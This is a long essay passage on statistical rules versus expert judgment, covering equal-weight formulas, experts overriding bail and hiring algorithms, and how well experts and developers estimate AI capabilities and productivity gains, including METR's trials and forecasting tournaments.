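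The ellipse result is surprising because the true rule wasn't linear. The experimenters calculated each value by multiplying pairs of features (size, shape and grayness) and adding the products. People who saw the right answer after every trial reached .84, while a plain sum of the three features reached .97. The Oregon row deserves more caution, since the judges' figure of .19 is based on only 23 students.

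Dawes explains the success of crude weights by a "flat maximum": near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the predictions. Take two unrelated cues, X and Y. One formula counts Y twice and the other counts X twice, which sounds like a serious disagreement, but their results correlate .80. Adding cues together also cancels some of the error in each. If M cues each have a validity of v and correlate c with one another, their equally weighted sum has a validity of

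M·v / √(M + M(M−1)·c)

If four cues each have a validity of .30 and correlate .20 with one another, adding them up raises the validity to .47 without anyone having to estimate weights.

Fitted weights need many cases to outweigh chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes puts the break-even point at about 15 or 20 cases per cue. With fewer, equal weights usually predict new cases better. Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), likewise says that an equal-weight formula is likely to predict new cases as well as the regression that was optimal in the original sample. The first row of the table is an exception. It has 861 patients and eleven cues, or about 78 patients per cue, and fitted weights did clearly better than equal weights (.46 against .34). But Goldberg's rule for the same patients, which weights five scales equally, reached .44, nearly as good as the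 fitted formula. Most of the improvement over .34 therefore came from choosing five useful scales out of eleven, and Goldberg needed patients with known diagnoses to choose them.

Equal weights work only when the cues are on a common scale and the direction of each cue is known. Without a common scale, the cue with the largest numbers dominates the total. An applicant's admission test score might lie between 500 and 800 and the grade average between 3 and 4, so adding the raw figures would practically ignore the grades. In the example with four cues, getting one direction wrong lowers the validity from .47 to .30, and getting two wrong reduces it to zero. A cue has no single direction if a high value is good or bad depending on the other cues. Dawes adds that the choice of weights may matter when cues are negatively related to one another.

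Experts choose a formula's variables and judge whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes concluded that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it, and compared them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than lesser experts but know which ones to look at. Once the variables are chosen, a good formula can be very short. Dawes predicted couples' happiness by subtracting how often they fought from how often they had sex. In a colleague's data, as retold in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the opposite. In a replication with 27 people at Oregon, the difference between the two rates correlated .40 with happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor by itself. In Libby's study of loan officers,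 the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

Since equal weights don't come from outcomes, people can also use them where no outcome is available. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and opponents said that the proposed one caused needless injury. Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those criteria, which were stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Dawes notes in a footnote, however, that all but eight of the bullets were plainly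 inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have picked one of those eight. The useful step was separating the policy question from the ballistics. The case is evidence that a rule can settle a dispute, but it doesn't show that the rule predicts well, because nobody checked the outcome.

Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that correlations don't reflect how harmful different mistakes are, such as admitting a weak student or refusing a good one. Dawes replied that a university with a fixed number of places needs only the best ranking of its applicants, and that correlation is a good measure of ranking. His answer is reasonable for admissions, but it doesn't help when judging one case against a fixed standard, such as a capability threshold, because a score can rank cases perfectly even when the cut-off is in the wrong place.

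### What follows from scoring by averages

Recht argues more generally that once people agree to judge predictions by their average score, statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition".

Take all the people whose recorded data are identical, such as prisoners with the same age group, offense and record. A forecaster who works only from those data has no basis for telling them apart, so everyone in the group gets the same prediction p, a probability between 0 and 1. Let q be the fraction of the group for whom the event later happens. A common way to score the forecast is squared error, also known as the Brier score, where lower is better. Each person for whom the event happens adds (1−p)² to the total, and each of the others adds p². The group's average is therefore

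q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q)

The forecaster controls only the term (p−q)², which is smallest when p equals q, so the best prediction is the group's own outcome rate, q. The remaining term, q(1−q), is uncertainty that these data can't remove. The score for the whole population is the average of the group scores, weighted by size, so predicting each group's rate is also the best policy overall.

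If 30 out of 100 prisoners with the same record reoffend, for example, predicting 30 percent for each gives an average squared error of .21. Suppose a parole officer instead gives half of them 10 percent and the other half 50 percent, based on impressions that have nothing to do with who reoffends. The officer's average prediction is still 30 percent, but the error rises to .25. The extra .04 comes from inconsistency, which lowers accuracy here just as a low Rs does in the lens model.

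Other ways of scoring change the best prediction, but it still depends on the same rate. If a prediction is simply right or wrong, the forecaster should predict whatever happens to most of the group. If missing a dangerous case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the forecaster should raise the alarm whenever the group's rate is above 10 percent. So penalties for errors of the kind Remus and Jenicke had in mind move the cut-off without giving the expert an advantage. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of metric determines the best procedure.

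Long before Recht, in 1942, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to reasoning from group rates at all. If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because his future depends on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint in medicine by arguing that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be as useless as the statistician's tables. Meehl granted that a clinician might notice something special about a case, but he wanted to count how often such hunches were right. When a clinician claims to be surer this time, others can check how often the same claim was right before.

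Recht's derivation correctly shows that no expert working from the same data can beat the right rule. But that rule uses the rates in the group being predicted, which nobody knows until afterward. In practice a rule has to be built on rates from past cases, and an expert can beat a rule that is bad or outdated.

Rates also become harder to estimate as the data become more detailed. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow for more than two million different records, but he had only 3,000 men, so most of the possible groups were empty. His score avoided this problem by treating men with the same total as alike even if their records differed. Formulas with equal or fitted weights do something similar, and any of these methods can miss a real pattern. C, the expert's knowledge of what a linear formula misses, can therefore still add something. If a table gave the outcome rate for every possible record,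 the expert could add only facts that nobody recorded, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. Suppose that the parole officer's impressions did pick up unrecorded facts, and that 10 percent of one half and 50 percent of the other reoffended. The officer's error would then be .17, lower than the table's .21.

### Where the argument stops

Recht sets three main limits on his conclusion. One is that there must be only a few possible outcomes, because a rule has nothing to count when the question is open-ended.

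The data must also be machine-readable. More of it is becoming so, since language models can now process written medical records, but someone may still have to observe a patient's expression and write it down. A rule can also predict poorly if entries are missing or the cues are uninformative.

Finally, the future has to resemble the past. Statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes, which is why technology companies constantly retrain their systems. Recht says medical risk scores can stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. He thinks the expert and the actuary are equally stuck if new cases have nothing in common with old ones. His derivation doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover an expert who understands how the outcome comes about and can reason from that instead of from frequencies. Such an expert might do better than the table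 or might only feel more confident, and a record of past cases of a different kind can't show which.

Recht also questions scoring by averages. A prisoner or a patient cares about the result in one case, and a doctor or a judge may consider benefits that no average score includes. These are reasons not to let accuracy decide everything, but they aren't evidence that experts are more accurate.

No published reply seems to have taken up Recht's derivation, and the notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* lists his paper only among works to read. In older work that bears on one of the derivation's assumptions, Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the lens model's correlations treat an error's seriousness as growing with the square of its size and as the same in both directions. They suspect that this is wrong for some real decisions. The objection doesn't undermine Recht's general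 argument, which allows any score fixed in advance, but the published figures on how far judges fall short of their models might look different under another score.

### Fast and frugal heuristics

In a separate line of research, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others take a much more favorable view of human judgment. They argue that people use simple shortcuts that work well in their usual surroundings. One of these "fast and frugal" heuristics is take-the-best. To decide which of two options scores higher on some measure, a person checks the most reliable cue first. If the options differ on that cue, the person chooses by it and ignores everything else. If they don't, the person moves on to the next cue.

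The notebook's author finds this research hard to reconcile with the studies that favor rules, and considers three possibilities. The comparative studies may be too artificial to show what clinicians can do. Or the shortcuts may fail in clinics because something about the conditions there makes ordinary judgment ineffective. Or clinical judgment may itself be a fast and frugal heuristic, less accurate than a formula but about as good as a brain can manage with little time and information. The author sees a problem with the third possibility, since clinicians match the statistics in some fields, and doesn't choose among the three.

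Karelaia and Hogarth's data offer mixed evidence. Judges did worst on tasks in which one cue outweighs all the lesser ones combined, although take-the-best should suit such tasks. Their average validity was .51 there, compared with .66 where all cues deserved equal weight. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that people need some expertise to use one-cue strategies correctly. However, most of the laboratory tasks used unrelated cues, while every field study had overlapping cues, as is usual in life. Where the overlap was high, judges reached .61 in field studies and only .36 in the laboratory. Only seven laboratory tasks fell into this group, but the difference is what one would expect if artificial tasks understate people's skill.

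The two bodies of research disagree more about people than about rules. Take-the-best is a mechanical rule once someone has written down the order of the cues and when to stop. Its successes, like those of the single financial ratio that beat the loan officers, are evidence that a good rule can be very simple. They support an expert's unaided judgment only if the expert follows the rule every time.

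## What happens when experts may override a rule

Few organizations rely on a rule alone. The federal parole board could set its score aside, and American courts that use risk scores still leave the bail decision to a judge. The usual defense of this arrangement is Meehl's example of a professor who regularly goes to the movies but has just broken his leg. No list of cues can include every fact of that kind, so an expert who overrode the rule only because of such facts would do better than the rule.

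The example is persuasive partly because the fact is certain, anyone can check it, and it nearly settles the outcome. Most reasons for overriding a rule are weaker. For instance, a psychiatrist may sense that a prisoner has changed. That impression may be right, but it could also be one of the random errors that made Goldberg's judges less accurate than models of their own judgments.

### How often an override has to be right

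Suppose a yes-or-no rule is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert overrides it in ten of the 100. With only two possible answers, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If four of the overrides are correct, the expert corrects four mistakes and makes six new ones, so the total falls to 78. In general, if a fraction p of n overrides are correct, the number of right answers changes by n(2p − 1), which is positive only if p is more than half.

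| Correct overrides out of ten | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 (overriding at random) | 74 |
| 4 | 78 |
| 5 | 80 |
| 8 | 86 |

The expert in the second row has some skill. The rule is wrong in 20 percent of all cases, but in 40 percent of the cases this expert overrides. The overrides still lower accuracy, because the rule is right in the other 60 percent.

A more accurate rule leaves experts even less room to improve on it. If the rule is right in 95 cases out of 100, an expert who overrides it ten times can at best match its accuracy, and only by catching all five of its mistakes.

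The required success rate for overrides changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing a dangerous case is again nine times as bad as a false alarm, changing "safe" to "dangerous" is worthwhile when more than one in ten of these changes is correct, whereas changing "dangerous" to "safe" requires more than nine in ten. An organization might reasonably make the first kind of override easier than the second. However, a rule whose cut-off already reflects this difference will classify a case as safe only when the estimated risk is below 10 percent. To justify changing that result to "dangerous", the expert needs information that raises the estimated risk above 10 percent, not just general caution.

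### Experiments in which experts saw the rule's answer

Goldberg showed some of his judges the rule's answer for each psychiatric profile and let them use or ignore it. Their accuracy improved, but they would have been right more often if they had always followed the rule.

Leli and Filskov also showed clinicians the rule's answer in their study of brain dysfunction. The experienced clinicians improved from 58 percent correct to 75 percent, but the rule alone was correct 83 percent of the time. To finish eight points below the rule, they must have wrongly reversed it in at least eight of every hundred cases. If they reversed it in 20 of every hundred, for example, only six of those reversals were correct.

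The clinicians did much better with the rule than without it, so a hospital that had relied on clinicians alone would gain by giving them the rule, but one that already used the rule would lose by letting them change its answers. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a rule see too many exceptions. They thought clinicians might have an advantage if they overrode it more sparingly, but in 1989 nobody had tested this properly.

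Overconfidence is one likely reason for the excess. Ruscio (2000) reviews evidence that people are usually more confident in their predictions than their accuracy justifies, and that they and others mistake this confidence for a sign of accuracy. He adds that people who strongly believe in their own clinical judgment are less likely to use decision aids. If so, the experts who most need the rule will be among the most likely to reject it.

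More recent experiments use AI systems in place of simple formulas. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, as in Leli and Filskov's study. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better alone and to increase it when the people were. It also led to losses in tasks that required a decision and better results in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

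It makes sense that the outcome depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the machine has made a mistake, and a weaker machine makes more mistakes for them to find. The results suggest that a person who is worse than the rule overall usually can't pick out the cases where they would do better than it. The results don't imply that adding a person always does harm.

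### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Participants in an experiment have little at stake and may lack the information they would have at work. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied real decisions at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-center jobs. (This Hoffman is an economist, not the parole researcher.) The firms had introduced an online test, whose maker had chosen the questions that best predicted earlier workers' performance. An algorithm graded every applicant green, yellow or red. Managers were supposed to consider the grade but could hire anyone they preferred.

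The main outcome was how long workers stayed in the job. Of those who had left by the end of the study, half had stayed no more than 99 days, even though the firms paid for training that often took weeks. The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer. Managers who had both the test and their own discretion therefore did better than managers who had only discretion.

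The researchers counted an exception to the test's ranking each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. The exception rate, which is this count divided by the largest number of exceptions possible in the pool, averaged 22 percent. Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. The test also helped less at locations where managers made more exceptions. It lengthened stays by about 26 percent at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at one with a rate one standard deviation higher.

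The data include hires but not job offers, which is a serious gap. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the manager would appear to have overruled the test despite following it. A location where green applicants turn down offers may also be an unattractive place to work, which would shorten stays for reasons unrelated to the manager. Hoffman and colleagues controlled for location, local unemployment and the mix of applicants. Their results also held when they used only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where managers were less likely to have run out of green applicants.

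If managers had been acting on good private information, the applicants they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer than the people they passed over. This can be checked more directly because some of those passed over were hired at the same place in a later month. Greens who had been passed over stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer when reds were hired as exceptions. Greens passed over for them stayed roughly 14 percent longer than the reds, and yellows roughly 12 percent longer.

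The researchers also had output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, which let them check whether managers had knowingly accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. They found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out small effects.

The study didn't assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so it can't show what would happen if a firm banned them. Hoffman and colleagues also warn against applying the result to more skilled work. They cite research in which expert reviewers' judgments of scientific proposals contained useful information that wasn't in CVs or other measures. The managers in their own study also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

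### Judges who overrule a bail score

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court learns whether the defendant would return for trial and avoid another arrest only if the judge releases him. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that this makes it hard to compare judges with an algorithm, because the algorithm would have released some of the people whom judges detained, and nobody can observe what those people would have done.

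Their study bears on overrides because they also trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behavior. Like Goldberg's models of his clinicians, it did better than the people it imitated. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. Judges see things that the records leave out, but responding to them made their decisions less consistent, which on balance did more harm than the extra information did good.

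*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020, in which 62 judges could reject an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The recommendation was based on two scores from 1 to 6, calculated from points for age, criminal record and current charges. Judges rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

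A judge who overrides the algorithm may simply want to release more or fewer people, which doesn't mean she predicts badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have failed to appear or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

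To answer this, they needed to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released. The way the court assigned cases helped. Which judge a defendant got within a given shift was close to random, so the judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the rate for everyone below that score. The researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, fitted a line, and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone below the score. Repeating this for each cut-off gave them the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate they needed. Without the near-random assignment, they could have said only that the share of judges worse than the algorithm was between 0 and 98 percent, depending on whether they assumed that all or none of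 the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The finding didn't depend on which kind of misconduct the researchers counted. Because judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, the researchers also weighted each kind by its cost to society, and 91 percent of judges still did worse. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90 percent in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

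They also estimated that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This result is more striking but less certain, because the standard error is 14 points and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. The algorithm was also only a little better than chance at these high release rates. The people it recommended for release had an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for all defendants, so a judge could do worse than both the algorithm and random release without being very bad.

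### What the better judges did differently

The 10 percent of judges who improved on the rule are the best evidence in these studies that a person can do so. They don't seem to have just been lucky. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of .64, after allowing for statistical noise.

To find out what set the better judges apart, the researchers divided all 62 into those who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm and everyone else. The second group is therefore broader than the 10 percent, but on average its members had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the first group's was 3.5 points above it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. They also used the facts in the score in much the same way. Both were 13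 to 15 points less likely to release defendants who were on probation or parole than others with the same score, even though the score already accounted for this.

The groups differed in how they used facts outside the score. Models that imitated each group's decisions using only the recorded facts performed about equally well. The better judges outperformed their model, and the worse judges did less well than theirs. In lens model terms, C was positive for the better judges, while any knowledge the worse judges had did not make up for their inconsistency.

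Most of these outside facts were written down. Judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so demeanor can't explain much. The worse judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a perceived threat to the community, which did predict misconduct.

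The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Such an event is roughly the opposite of a broken leg, because it is vivid but almost irrelevant to the case at hand.

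Angelova and colleagues asked the judges what mattered to them in deciding whether to require money bail. The worse judges gave far more weight to race and other demographic facts, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. The survey can't prove that these considerations made the better judges more accurate, but their answers fit their decisions. They more often ordered drug treatment or supervision and less often required money.

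Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and others, who found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. But Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. In child welfare, some researchers have found that caseworkers' overrides made decisions more accurate.

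### Checklists that leave the conclusion open

Psychologists who assess the risk of violence have developed a compromise called structured professional judgment. The assessor rates each factor on a fixed list of risk factors, then reaches an overall conclusion without adding up the ratings by formula. The HCR-20, a widely used example, has twenty items about a person's history, current mental state and future circumstances. Because every assessor must consider the same evidence, the checklist should remove some of the inconsistency that weakens ordinary clinical judgment, while still letting the assessor give extra weight to an unusual fact.

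Some researchers have rejected this compromise. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, quote a 1998 book by Quinsey and colleagues that calls for "the complete replacement of existing practice with actuarial methods" in assessing violent offenders. They contrast it with a 2005 study by Douglas, Yeoman and Boer, who compared several measures of violence risk in a sample of criminal offenders. The assessors' structured judgments on the HCR-20 were as strongly related to later violence as the actuarial measures were. Douglas and his colleagues concluded that the results didn't support a strict claim of actuarial superiority.

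The study is encouraging for checklists, but it covers a single sample, and Douglas co-wrote the HCR-20. If the structured judgment predicts only as well as a score, as it did here, the assessor's final step hasn't added any accuracy on average, although it may still produce a more useful explanation or treatment plan. The result is also weak evidence about unaided judgment, because the checklist specified which evidence to consider and required a rating for each item, much as a rule would.

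Gottfredson and Moriarty would not prefer clinical judgment to a statistical prediction, but they think probation officers should do more than fill in forms, partly because an officer may notice a rare event that the formula omits. They also quote the psychologist Richard Darlington, who thought the most accurate systems generally mix human judgment and statistics "according to prescribed rules". Under that approach, the expert's opinion is one input to the decision and cannot override the others.

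### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

An override is most likely to help when it uses a fact that the rule leaves out and that helps predict the outcome. It is likely to hurt when the expert counts something the rule already includes, as the bail judges did with probation and parole, or reacts to something merely memorable. Experts may find it hard to tell which kind of override they are making, since the judge who had just dealt with a violent rearrest, for example, presumably felt that she was being careful.

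The number of overrides is a less reliable guide to performance. In the hiring study, managers who made more exceptions got worse results, which suggests a limit on exceptions might help. But in the bail study, judges who overrode more often did no worse than the others, so a limit could have stopped as many good overrides as bad ones. The judges' years of experience didn't predict their performance either. The only background fact that did was a career in law enforcement, with former police officers about 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

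Public pressure doesn't seem to make people override rules more wisely. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges may have wanted protection from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* reports a similar influence in the other direction. She compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. In her view, the recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can point to it if something goes wrong but has no such cover if she overrides it.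 Some agreement with a rule may therefore reflect caution about blame rather than a belief that the rule is right.

Restricting overrides to people with a good record is hard, because it takes many cases to identify them. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 610 cases per judge. They estimated that about 10 percent of judges were better than the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify reliably which ones. Most organizations have far fewer cases per person.

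It may be easier to track how often each reason for an override is right than to track each person's record. If everyone who overrides a rule has to state the fact behind the decision, an organization can pool the overrides that cite the same fact and count how often they were right, as Meehl wanted to do with clinicians' hunches. If they are consistently right, that fact can be added to the rule. The aggravating factors in the bail reports are a good candidate. They predicted misconduct, but the algorithm didn't use them, and many of the judges who could have made up for the omission gave them too little weight.

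## How well experts judge AI capabilities and their effects

Some experts judge much better than the bail judges and hiring managers did. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

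### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite expectations about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan and needed no other. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. He stayed just as sure after figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The setting must offer cues that have a stable relation to what happens next, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

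A neonatal nurse meets both conditions, because infections produce early signs and the nurse sees many sick infants and soon learns which were infected. Long-term political forecasters meet neither, because history is too complex to have reliable cues and they learn the outcomes only years later. Philip Tetlock studied such forecasters for about fifteen years and found that experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

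Kahneman and Klein also draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed occupations with and without real expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters did well. Clinical psychologists, admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors did poorly, and these are largely the professionals whom rules outperformed in the comparative studies. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at only some parts of their work. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think that most professionals have it.

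AI evaluators are probably better at some judgments than others. They quickly learn whether a model solved a programming task or whether a better prompt raised its score, so they can become good at predicting such results. They rarely learn whether they were right that a model would be useless to someone building a weapon. Shanteau also found that experts do better with things that stay the same, and AI models change every few months.

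Evaluators can't easily tell by introspection which of their judgments rest on skill. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their evidence fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Five biology tests that cover much the same knowledge could therefore make an evaluator very sure of a conclusion that one test would support almost as well.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, take a more hopeful view. They build automated systems that grade AI models' answers by standards drawn from experts, and argue that important tasks in medicine, finance and intelligence analysis may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, though intelligence analysts were on Shanteau's list of poor performers. In their first application, two experts graded the sources in AI answers about the news. Their agreement was .83 on one measure and .69 on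 another, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that experts can apply a written standard consistently, but it doesn't show that their judgments are accurate, since two people can agree and both be wrong.

Kahneman and Klein also set demanding conditions for rules, which need the right variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little risk that changing circumstances will make them obsolete. The lack of outcome data that keeps an AI evaluator from learning by experience would also keep a statistician from fitting a rule.

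### Developers' estimates of their own speed

The most direct test of how well people judge an AI tool they have used is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which averaged about two hours each. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

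Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. A later post, METR (2026), gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer. Even if the tasks took only 2 percent longer, the developers' later estimate was 22 percentage points too optimistic.

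The same developers were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at .64 when they could use AI and .59 when they couldn't. They get feedback on these forecasts every time they finish a task. But they don't do the same task twice, so they never find out how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it. This may explain why many hours of using AI barely changed their estimate of how much it helped.

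Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could have made the work feel faster than it was.

Anthropic's graders made the same kind of estimate about Mythos 5.2 when they judged that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. We can't infer from the trial whether their estimate is likely to be too high or too low, because the graders were judging other people's work in a different field.

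The trial was small and covered people who already knew their large, mature projects very well. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. The measured slowdown also applies only to early-2025 tools.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that AI made the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial 18 percent faster, with an interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. METR considers these figures unreliable, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want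 to do without it. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks.

Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the original one, since they rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Two of the wordings produced different answers when they should have produced about the same one.

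METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans toward the first explanation but can't test it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said Anthropic's staff survey deserved little weight, partly because it is difficult to get calibrated answers.

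### Forecasts of test scores

People have tended to underestimate progress on AI tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

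Experts and superforecasters both did badly on questions about three language model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent respectively, and superforecasters had given them 9, 7 and 20 percent. A forecast of 25 percent isn't necessarily a mistake when the event happens, but both groups' forecasts were too low on all three tests. This was probably because people had underestimated how fast language models in general would improve, which makes the forecasts closer to one mistake than to three independent ones.

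Biology experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

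The median expert in that survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI passed the virology test. After AI had passed the test, the institute surveyed 77 forecasters for a later study, and their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 percent. The later question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, which should, if anything, have raised the estimate. This suggests that what experts say in advance about how much a test result would worry them is a poor guide to how worried experts will be once it arrives, though the two groups were different, so it doesn't prove that anybody was inconsistent.

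In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

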